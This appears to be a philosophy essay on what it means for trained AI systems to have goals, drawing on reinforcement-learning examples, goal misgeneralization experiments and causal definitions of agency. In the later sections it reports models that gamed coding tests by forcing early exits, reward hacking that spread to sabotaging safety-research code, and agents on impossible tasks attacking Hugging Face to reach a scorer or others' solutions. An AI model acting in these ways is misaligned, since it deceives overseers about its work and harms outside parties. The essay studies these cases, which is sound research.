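Suppose a mouse has to take two steps along a corridor to reach cheese. The first step brings no reward, and the second brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Let *γ* be 0.9 and *α* be 0.5, and let the estimates for both steps start at 0. The program updates the estimate for each step as the mouse takes it.

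| Episode | Value of first step | Value of second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 | 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.225 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45 | 0.75 + 0.5(1 − 0.75) = 0.875 |

In episode 1 the mouse gets the cheese, but only the second step gains any value, because the program had already updated the first. In episode 2 the first step leads to a situation from which the program now expects 0.5, so the first step gains value too. If the corridor were three steps long, the first step would not gain value until episode 3. Over many episodes, the values in the table approach 0.9 and 1.

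Suppose the maze also has a side passage at the start, where a crumb worth 0.3 ends the episode at once. After one, two and three visits, the value of going for the crumb is 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625. After the same number of tries, the value of the first step toward the cheese is 0, 0.225 and 0.45. The crumb therefore has the higher value after one try of each route, the two are equal after two tries, and the cheese has the higher value after three. A method that learned only from immediate reward would have kept the value of the first step toward the cheese at 0. But the mouse needs to keep trying both routes. If it always took the action with the higher value, it would choose the crumb every time after trying each route once, so Q-learning programs usually make some moves at random.

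Suppose that in episode 4 an experimenter removes the cheese just after the first step. The program has already raised that step's value to about 0.62, as it would have done if the cheese had stayed. The second step then brings no reward, and its value falls from 0.875 to about 0.44. The first step's value does not fall until episode 5, when it drops to about 0.51. Whether the cheese stays in episode 4 has no effect on that episode's first step, which depends on the cheese in episodes 1 to 3 through values stored in the computer before the mouse moved. We can therefore say that the mouse took the step because such steps had led to cheese, which is close to what Wright's formula requires.

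### Which systems learn for later success

Butlin works through several other kinds of program.

| System | What it does | An agent, for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo control | Plays many full episodes and averages the reward that followed each action | Yes |
| R-Max | Learns tables of what each action leads to, then searches several steps ahead | Yes |
| Planner | Searches ahead with a model that its programmer supplied | No, because it learns nothing |
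| Slot-machine learner | Learns which of several levers pays best | Generally no, because its choices don't change its situation |
| Imitator | Learns by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | No, because its learning ignores consequences |
| Basic language model | Learns to predict the next word of existing text | No, because its outputs in training don't affect its inputs |

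Butlin also holds that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after its developers stop training it and fix its weights, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. An account based on what a system does "in the moment" would not require a long history, but Butlin argues that it would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari network, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

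The imitator is the hardest case for Butlin. It could make the same moves as the original in every maze, so the statement "it turns left to get the cheese" would be equally useful for predicting both. Butlin accepts this but says that their histories differ. During the original's training, the effects of its moves changed its weights, whereas the imitator's training only compared its moves with a list. But the moves are on that list because they had led to reward for the original, so past cheese is one of the indirect causes of the imitator's left turn. The same is true of a program made by copying the original's weights file. It would be odd if copying the file preserved the goal but copying the moves did not, since the two programs behave alike and owe their behaviour to the same past successes. Butlin's condition seems better as an account of how goals first arise than of which systems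 have them now.

Butlin's verdict on language models applies only to those trained only to predict text. When such a model writes a long text, each word becomes part of its next input, but its training never rewarded it for making use of this. Developers now commonly train language models further by reinforcement learning, often on tasks in which the model issues a command, receives the result and continues. Its outputs then affect its later inputs during training, so it can meet his condition. The case is less clear when people or another program score a finished answer. If each word counts as an output, earlier words affect later inputs and the reward comes at the end of an episode, but if the whole answer counts as one output, the model is more like the slot-machine learner.

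Butlin says that he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. That difference matters because the mouse in the corridor and R-Max, two programs that both learned from past outcomes, would respond differently if a reward changed. If the cheese became worthless while the mouse was elsewhere, the stored value of the first step would stay the same until the mouse had walked the corridor again. Only R-Max works out where an action leads before taking it, so it could change its choice at once if its table of rewards changed, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less after the pellets had made them ill.

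Some things persist because of their effects without having a function, such as ice that keeps open a crack in a rock. But Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that natural selection and learning from feedback do give rise to functions. AlexNet's weights have functions in this sense. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems because the whole system acts over an episode. He explains a learner's actions by what they contribute to reward. This explanation by itself leaves open whether a network that always found the cheese in the same corner has learned to pursue the cheese or the corner.

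### Goals from designers and users

Someone might accept this account of learning and still deny that the goal belongs to the machine, because people chose the reward, built the maze and decided when to stop training. On this view, an AI system may be autonomous in that it identifies and pursues goals, but it depends on the human goals and values that went into its design. This makes good sense as a view about responsibility, since it would be wrong to blame a delivery robot for injuring someone and excuse the company.

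It is less convincing as a view about explanation. A sheepdog also depends on human goals, since people bred it to herd and trained it with rewards. But when the dog runs round the flock to cut off a stray, its goal is to stop the stray, regardless of what the farmer is thinking about.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, defends designer-given goals in more detail. An oak tree grows because of its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people give it that end. Fourie thinks that AI systems likewise get their ends from design, training and deployment. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to answer the objection that machines often do things nobody wanted. Something is hypothetically necessary if a certain end requires it, as a house requires bricks and beams. If developers reward a system for long-range planning and then run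 it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to succeed, even though nobody asked it to.

This is a good reply where the unwanted behaviour is a means to the imposed end. It doesn't cover a mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner, because passing the cheese isn't a means to getting it. Fourie also allows for accidents, in which separate causal chains happen to cross. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money. Perhaps it was an accident in this sense that the training mazes taught the network to go to the corner. But after training, the mouse goes there in maze after maze, which isn't an accident, and the network's training explains this regularity better than the designers' intentions do.

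### Goals from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that goals come from the way an organism keeps itself going. A living body would fall apart if its activity stopped, and each part depends on the others to prevent this. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump, which gives pumping a standard of success that nobody assigned. They extend this idea from the body to behaviour. Habits grow stronger with use, and an animal's habits form a mutually supporting network that its own activity maintains.

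Barandiaran and Rama conclude that behaviour is directed at a goal only if success and failure affect what the animal does next. After a failure, it may adjust its attempt, try another way, or give up and turn to something that fits its other goals. A robot may stop when it completes a task, but if it was only following a sequence of instructions, the "success" exists only for an observer. They therefore accept that artefacts can be goal-directed in a loose sense, toward ends that people assign, but deny that artefacts have purposes of their own.

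One could reply that failure does affect a reinforcement learner. When the cheese was missing in episode 4, the value of each step had fallen by the next episode, and after enough failures the mouse would have gone for the crumb instead. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that failure does not harm the program itself, which runs just as well with low values as with high ones.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) develop this answer in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. A reinforcement learner gets its reward function from an engineer, so they call its standard of success "borrowed, not generated". Rewarding the system for curiosity doesn't help, because an engineer chose that reward too. Saying that animals get their rewards from evolution isn't enough either, because evolution can't begin until there are things that survive and copy themselves. Hamidi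 and Deacon think the series of borrowed standards ends only with a system that keeps itself in existence. Their simplest model has two chemical processes. One produces molecules that assemble into a container, and the container keeps the first process from running down. This system can succeed or fail at persisting regardless of what anyone wants from it.

This is the best argument for the self-maintenance view, because it identifies a standard that doesn't come from a designer, a user or an observer. But the argument is about where standards ultimately come from, and we can often explain behaviour without knowing that. A child who practises the piano because her parents praise her may have got her standard from them, but their praise still explains why she practises.

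Barandiaran and Rama's main example also fits an explanation by past outcomes. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there, at least three times. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The error becomes more common with more rounds at A. After the failed search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests they expected to find the toy. The earlier successes at A explain both why the infant reached to the wrong place and why it was reaching for the toy.

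Barandiaran and Rama give a similar example of a bird that migrates to a breeding ground ruined by climate change. They hold that the place still guides the bird's flight, even though it no longer provides what the bird needs and flying there no longer helps it survive or breed. An explanation of why the bird goes there and not somewhere better has to mention that birds once bred there successfully.

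## What "tends to bring about" means for a trained network, from 2022

Wright's formula covers a bird that flies to a ruined breeding ground if "tends" can refer to the past. The bird then flies there for the sake of breeding because such flights tended to lead to breeding. The people who train a network choose its training situations and can log every reward, whereas nobody has a record of the flights that shaped the bird. This should make the formula easier to apply to a network, but in practice even a complete log can leave the network's goal unclear.

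### Training conditions and conditions of use

Suppose a maze program always steers its mouse to the top-right corner. The cheese was there in 95 of its 100 training runs. After training, users put the cheese on one of 100 squares at random, so going to the corner now leads the mouse to the cheese in about 1 run in 100, ignoring runs in which it happens to touch the cheese on the way. Clause (i) of the formula, that the behaviour tends to bring about the goal, is true in the training conditions and false in the users' conditions, although the weights are the same in both.

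The best reply appeals to clause (ii), that the behaviour occurs *because* of the tendency. A tendency must therefore have affected the program, and only the training runs changed its weights. The relevant tendency is the one that held under the training conditions, not in the mazes users supplied later. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that a rat that keeps pressing a disconnected lever does so to get food.

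But the reply has the awkward implication that the mouse heads for the corner for the sake of the cheese even while running past the cheese. The rat, by contrast, would presumably eat a pellet it found on the way to the lever.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the five training runs with the cheese elsewhere need not have corrected the program. Let *α* be the share of training mazes in which heading for the corner can reduce reward, and let the most reward available in any maze be 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average by at most *α*. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy within *ε* of the best. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can stop at the corner policy. In the invented case *α* is 0.05, so training that can stop at an average of 0.95 can end with that policy. The theorem doesn't show that a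 network *will* learn to go to the corner, which depends on what is easier for it to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained networks on small maze games, varying *α* from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and networks given ordinary training learned to go to that corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and placing it elsewhere in about 1% of the mazes was enough to stop the network from going to an empty dish. So a behaviour that brings cheese in 95% of training mazes might survive training in one game and disappear in the other.

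They also tried methods that choose training mazes by *regret*, the gap between the reward the best policy would get in a maze and the reward the current policy gets. A mouse that goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it misses cheese elsewhere, so training keeps returning to the mazes where it fails. All of these methods taught the network to go to the cheese when only 1% of the mazes generated had the cheese away from the corner. The methods were less reliable in a harder game with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how much reward was available.

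The mazes generated were the same for the ordinary and the regret-based methods, and going to the corner would have led to the cheese in about 99% of them. Only ordinary training produced a network that went to the corner. The tendency that matters for clause (ii) therefore depends on which successes and failures changed the weights, and by how much, as well as on the success rate over the available mazes.

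### Outcomes that came together in training

Even when the training conditions are settled, a behaviour may have brought about several outcomes in them. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. In training, the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end, so running right tended to bring about four outcomes equally reliably: reaching the coin, reaching the wall, ending the level and earning the reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still ran its character to the end, usually past the coin.

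The coin did have some influence. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a character that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the trained network missed it less often. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the network learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

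To test whether the original network was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. "Move right" therefore explains the network's behaviour better than "go to the wall", although running right had led to the wall in every successful training run.

A defender of Wright can reply that clause (ii) was meant to settle such cases. Several tendencies were present, and the goal is the outcome whose tendency produced the behaviour. This reply is good in principle, but applying it requires knowing why learning gave more weight to one of several equally reliable outcomes.

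*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. Brown and Young trained networks to reach an object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some of the networks on a different object in a second stage. In their main analysis of preferences, they put two objects in the maze, ran each of 108 networks 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, and counted how often it reached each object first.

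Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network and assumed that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of choosing one object over the other. If a cross scores 1 more than a ring, the network should choose the cross about 73% of the time. If the ring also scores 1 more than a diamond, the network should choose the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. When tested on pairs that weren't used to fit them, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often 89.73% of the time. That makes it reasonable to talk about what a network prefers, but it doesn't show that the network represents outcomes. A network would also choose consistently if each colour and shape just added a fixed amount to its tendency to choose an object.

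Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour. In a smaller test, Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more. They trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, and when it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In both experiments, shape and colour had been equally reliable signs of reward during training, so the preference must come from something else, such as the pictures, the network or the learning method.

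The order of training mattered too. Brown and Young model this with a few numbers for how much a network values each feature. In a much simplified version, an object's score is the value of its shape plus the value of its colour, and all values start at 0. Each stage of training raises the score of its goal object to 3, with two-thirds of any rise going to shape and one-third to colour. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 2 and "red" a value of 1. A black cross already has a score of 2, so training on it next raises the score by only 1, and "black" gets a third of that.

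| Value after both stages | Red cross, then black cross | Black cross, then red cross | Red cross, then black ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Black | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

If both stages are equally long and equally successful, the networks in the first two columns have had the same number of successes with red and with black objects. But given a red ring and a black ring, the first network would choose the red one about 66% of the time, and the second would choose the black one about 66% of the time. The real networks behaved in broadly this way. A feature that both goals shared grew stronger and limited the value the new feature gained, and features from the first goal often kept some value after the second stage. A count of past successes therefore doesn't determine the goal. Wright's formula can accommodate this, since its "because"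 was not meant to mean "as often as", but applying the formula requires a theory of how the network learns.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude more generally that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because one can always add detail to a description of the goal. For example, a mouse's goal could be described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

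Some of the alternative descriptions of the goal are easy to test. An experimenter can replace one piece of cheese with another and see whether the mouse still goes to it. Others don't apply to a maze program, because nothing in it corresponds to hunger. If no change in the input or the training would distinguish two descriptions, there may be no fact about which one gives the goal. But it is still a fact that the CoinRun network didn't stop at the wall. This seems to show that goals can be vague, but not that they depend on the observer.

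### Reward and what the network pursues

Reward has a stronger claim to be the goal than the other outcomes that occurred with it in CoinRun. The network would still have learned to run right if there had been a reward at the wall and no coin, but nothing would have trained it to if there had been a coin and no reward. Running right therefore occurs because it tended to bring about reward, and the coin and the wall mattered only because reward came with them. Wright's original formula seems to make reward the goal of everything that reinforcement learning produces.

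Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the conclusion that a network trained with reward will pursue reward. Its example is a network rewarded for picking up rubbish. Training strengthens computations that respond to things in the input, and the reward usually isn't in the input. The network could come to pursue reward as well as rubbish, but only if computations concerned with reward were active and training strengthened them.

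Turner also considers a system that understands its own training and could press the button that delivers its reward. If the system cares about picking up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because the reward would strengthen its tendency to press the button and might weaken its interest in picking up rubbish.

Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution. People enjoy rich food because this enjoyment helped their ancestors have descendants, but most people at dinner want the food itself. The effect that explains why the appetite exists is therefore different from what these people want.

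The CoinRun results support Turner's side. Training also used a critic, a component that learned to estimate future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the character reached the wall, but the character always went through. If the policy had been pursuing reward as the critic estimated it, the character would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Turner's point is that this mismatch isn't surprising, because a policy doesn't use the critic when it chooses a move.

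Language models are a harder test because they can often read about how their work will be scored. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program exit early in a way that counted as success, and it sometimes wrote out its plan to cheat beforehand. Unlike the CoinRun network, which lost reward when the coin moved, this model got full reward for work that nobody wanted.

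Results like this refute the claim that trained systems never pursue their score, although Turner's argument doesn't depend on it. The model's behaviour fits "make the tests pass" as well as it fits "get reward", and passing the tests had brought reward throughout training. Distinguishing the two would require a situation where the model has information showing that passing the tests brings no reward, or that failing them does.

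A study from Anthropic the same year gives better evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it earned similar rewards for similar acts and still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

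Requiring a goal to meet two conditions would repair the formula. The goal's past occurrence must help to explain the system's behaviour, and that behaviour must adjust to what would bring the goal about now. In CoinRun, reward meets only the first condition, since the network ignores the coin that would bring the reward. Getting farther right meets both. This brings the formula closer to Stout's view that a goal explanation needs a process that adapts to the situation. It also means that a training log is not enough to identify a network's goal without tests of the finished network.

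### Words learned because they matched a text

Most language models begin by learning to predict text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "To reach the station, turn left", and the model has to predict the last word. If it gives "left" a probability of 0.2, its error on the usual measure is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the weights to make "left" more probable, and at a probability of 0.5 the error is about 0.69. The next word the model receives comes from the text, whatever the model predicted.

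When the trained model tells someone to turn left, its answer may well tend to bring that person to the station. But clause (ii) is false, because no one's arrival at the station affected the model's weights during training. The model learned to say "left" because the word matched the training data, which is why Butlin doesn't count this kind of training as a source of goals.

Past arrivals arguably influenced the model indirectly, because people write "turn left" partly because such directions have worked, and the model learned from what they wrote. Past success has a similar indirect influence on a program trained to copy another program's moves. This is a fair point about a model trained only on good directions. But ordinary text also contains mistakes, lies and characters in novels who send their enemies the wrong way, and training rewards the model equally for predicting those. Training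 therefore selected the model's words for their resemblance to what people wrote, even though the writers may have chosen their words for the effects.

Later reinforcement learning changes this, because the model now produces answers and training depends on how they score. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. Suppose one of four answers gives the right directions and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. After this training, the model says "turn left" partly because saying it brought about a high score.

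In training, the model's directions to the station brought about a score, and what earned a high score depended on how the answer was graded. A program that checks the route against a map rewards correct directions, while a person who rates the answer without trying the route rewards directions that look correct. Neither score depends on whether anyone reaches the station. The explanation "It said that to help the user get there" therefore goes beyond the training history, unless the model has come to pursue the user's arrival because good directions usually earned high scores.

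The formula also fits some parts of a single answer but not others. The model may have learned the answer's grammar and street names from prediction, and the habit of answering the question from reinforcement. Brown and Young found that early training leaves lasting preferences in small maze-playing networks. Those networks never learned from text, so the finding may not mean that prediction has a lasting effect on what a language model pursues.

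### Goals that arrive in a prompt

A user may ask a language model for something nobody has asked for before, such as a rail journey through seven named towns in reverse alphabetical order. The model checks timetables, rejects two routes and proposes a third. It seems right to say that the model rejected the two routes in order to find one that met the request. But no earlier behaviour had brought about that outcome.

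The usual reply is that training selected a more general capacity, doing what a request describes, because this had tended to satisfy requests. The model works on the rail journey because of that tendency, and the prompt supplies the particular goal. The pointer machine is a simpler case. Its designer might have kept the rule *x* + *k*(*g* − *x*) because it worked for settings of 10, 20 and 30. If someone now enters 317, past success still explains why the machine has the rule, but the pointer moves toward 317 because of the present setting, although no pointer has ever been there.

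This seems to be the best reply, but it gives up the idea that history alone determines the goal. Something inside the system has to carry the new goal from the prompt to the behaviour, as the stored setting does in the pointer machine, and whether a network contains such a thing depends on its internal structure. The reply also assumes that training selected a capacity to pursue *stated goals*. The same rewards could also be described as selecting a capacity to produce whatever the scorer accepts, and both descriptions fit as long as the scorer accepts only work that does what was asked.

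When a goal is impossible, success can't show whether a system is pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so judged by results alone, a random walk is as good a way to pursue it as any other. But a mouse that explores each passage once and doesn't return to dead ends is behaving like one that is searching, and an experimenter can add some cheese to see whether the search stops there. This works if the mouse has come across cheese before, because its way of searching may have succeeded in the past even though this search can't.

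An impossible task can also help to show whether a language model pursues the stated goal or the score. Once it learns that the code it has to fix can't be fixed, a model that pursues the stated goal can only report this or try again, while one that pursues the score may look for another way to pass. Such a search would be good evidence about the model's goal if there were no other reason for it, but the model might, for instance, be checking whether somebody else had managed the task.

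METR, which evaluates AI systems, faced this kind of uncertainty in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It considered two goals that could explain why OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in which many of the tasks were impossible. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. METR says that the two motives were often ambiguous and that its investigators had no time to inspect the tags in detail, so the finding that most agents were tagged with both motives is a better guide to what they wanted than the estimates of their main motive.

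## Defining goals by intervention in causal models, from 2018

METR relied largely on an AI system's reading of the logs to judge which motive best fitted each agent. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have tried to replace such judgements with definitions that one can calculate or test by experiment. Some compare how well different hypotheses predict a system's behaviour. Others depend on how the system would behave if its actions had different effects.

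### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing hypotheses. A *device* follows a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. An *agent* does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, watches the system, and then applies Bayes' rule:

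P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations and, with four possible moves in each, more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent's goal had to be one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. It classified running in circles and turning at every wall as device behaviour. Random moves fitted both hypotheses badly, but the device hypothesis got 92% of the probability.

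The result depends on which goals and rules the observer allows. For example, someone might say that the triangle that turns at walls "wants to avoid walls", but that goal wasn't on the list. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. Another difficulty arises if a device can be any program. A program can contain a goal and a search for the best way to reach it, so the description of an agent as a device is never much longer than the goal plus the search procedure. A maze program of that kind is both an agent and a device, and comparing the lengths of the two descriptions won't show that either is wrong.

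Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two further objections. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. Second, the method uses only what the system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be ideal for some result. Their example is a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed to do so, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

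### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues begin with a mouse in the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability *p* it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the other side. The mouse can't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

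| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A *causal influence diagram* represents a problem like this with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Here one arrow goes from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Each variable is one of three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for something an agent chooses. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for what the agent is trying to maximise, in this case 1 for cheese and 0 for none. Every other variable is a chance node, drawn as a circle. The mouse's position is a chance node because the ice helps determine it.

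The person who draws the diagram usually assumes which nodes are decisions (squares) and which are goals (diamonds). But the arrows would be the same if a coin toss sent the mouse left or right, and then there would be no decision or goal. Justifying the squares and diamonds therefore requires finding a difference between the mouse and the coin that the arrows don't show.

### Variables for mechanisms

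Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. To make this precise, they give each variable in the diagram a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is *p*, the one for getting the cheese is *q*, and the one for the mouse's choice is its policy, such as "always go right".

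An experimenter can then make two kinds of intervention, in roughly Woodward's sense of changing only one factor. One changes an ordinary variable in a single run, for instance by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left. The mouse had no warning, so its policy stays the same. The other changes a mechanism variable in every run from now on, for instance by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. After enough runs, a mouse that learns will start to go left, while a coin will still land heads half the time.

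The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism variable to another, say from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*. Call it *terminal* if *V*'s mechanism still responds after the experimenter has cut off *W*'s effects on everything else, but stops responding once the experimenter cuts off *V*'s effects.
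3. If a terminal arrow goes from *W*'s mechanism to *V*'s, then *V* is a decision and *W* is a utility. Any variable without such an arrow is a chance variable.

Step 2 separates ends from means. The mouse's policy responds to *p*, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of its position to its policy. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice. That arrow isn't terminal, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this diagram, so there is nothing to cut off, and the mouse still adapts to *q*. It stops adapting to *q* if its choice no longer affects where it goes. The arrow from *q* to the policy is therefore terminal, which makes the choice a decision and the cheese the goal.

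The procedure also distinguishes side effects from goals. If turning left began to use ten times as much electricity, a mouse that learns only from cheese would still turn left, so there would be no arrow from the mechanism of electricity use to the mouse's policy.

### Wright's "because" as an experiment

Wright's formula requires that the mouse turns left *because* turning left tends to bring it to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues don't discuss Wright, but their procedure can test this requirement experimentally. An experimenter can set the tendency through *p* and *q*. If the experimenter reverses it and gives the system a chance to respond, and the system still turns left, then the tendency wasn't the reason it turned left.

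The arrow from *q* to the policy doesn't require backward causation, even though the mouse chooses before it gets the cheese. Here *q* is a standing fact about where the cheese usually is, not the event of getting it at the end of this run, and it affects the policy through earlier runs. Kenton and colleagues note that their definition matches a description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, but the definition still keeps causes before their effects. It also allows for failure. If someone takes the cheese away just after the mouse has chosen, this changes only an ordinary variable in one run, and the policy and the goal stay the same.

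A drawback of the definition is that it generally excludes machines that have finished learning. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a heater altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent under their definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy with fixed weights generally counts as an agent only when considered together with its training. Testing for adaptation may therefore require training a new network for each intervention, which is easy for a small maze game but very expensive for a large language model.

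Retraining may also fail to show how the finished network behaves. The maze network of Langosco and colleagues, taken together with its training, presumably passes the adaptation test for the cheese, since training with the cheese elsewhere would have sent the mouse there. Yet the finished network still steered the mouse past the cheese. For predicting what a deployed network will do, the finished network's behaviour is more useful than the result of retraining.

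Adaptation is also not a good test of the finished network on its own. Suppose a network with fixed weights steers the mouse to the cheese wherever it is, and someone then swaps the controls, so that "left" moves the mouse right. The network will keep sending the mouse the wrong way. It fails the test, but most people would say that it was trying to reach the cheese and didn't know about the controls. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a person that an action now has different consequences. A language model told the same thing may also choose differently, even though its weights haven't changed.

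The procedure is more useful for checking other people's diagrams. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a system that recommends content, which might learn to push people toward extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. In the diagram for this proposal, the system seemed to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system would be adapting to its own influence on people, which the original diagram didn't show.

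Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right diagram, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best policy after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Real learners don't always satisfy the first assumption. For example, they model a learner with a critic as two agents, a critic whose goal is to estimate reward accurately and an actor whose goal is to get whatever the critic rates highly. The trained CoinRun network didn't behave like that actor, because it ran its character through the wall where the critic's estimate was highest.

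The results also depend on which variables are in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues compare the choice of variables to the choice of a frame of reference, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to prediction but keep the causal diagrams. They point out that nothing in *Discovering Agents* settles which variables are mechanisms. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them. The procedure also gives a yes or no, whereas they want a measure of degree. They define a variable as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one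 can predict it well by assuming it is optimising that function.

To calculate this, one needs to know what the hypothesis predicts about an agent that isn't perfect. MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a policy could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it with as much randomness, or entropy, as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond that level of success. For a single choice, these policies have the form

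P(action) ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of the action)

where *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for a random guess.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is *β* = ln 2, which gives weights of exp(ln 2) = 2 for going to the cheese and exp(−ln 2) = 0.5 for going the other way. The predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or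 about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

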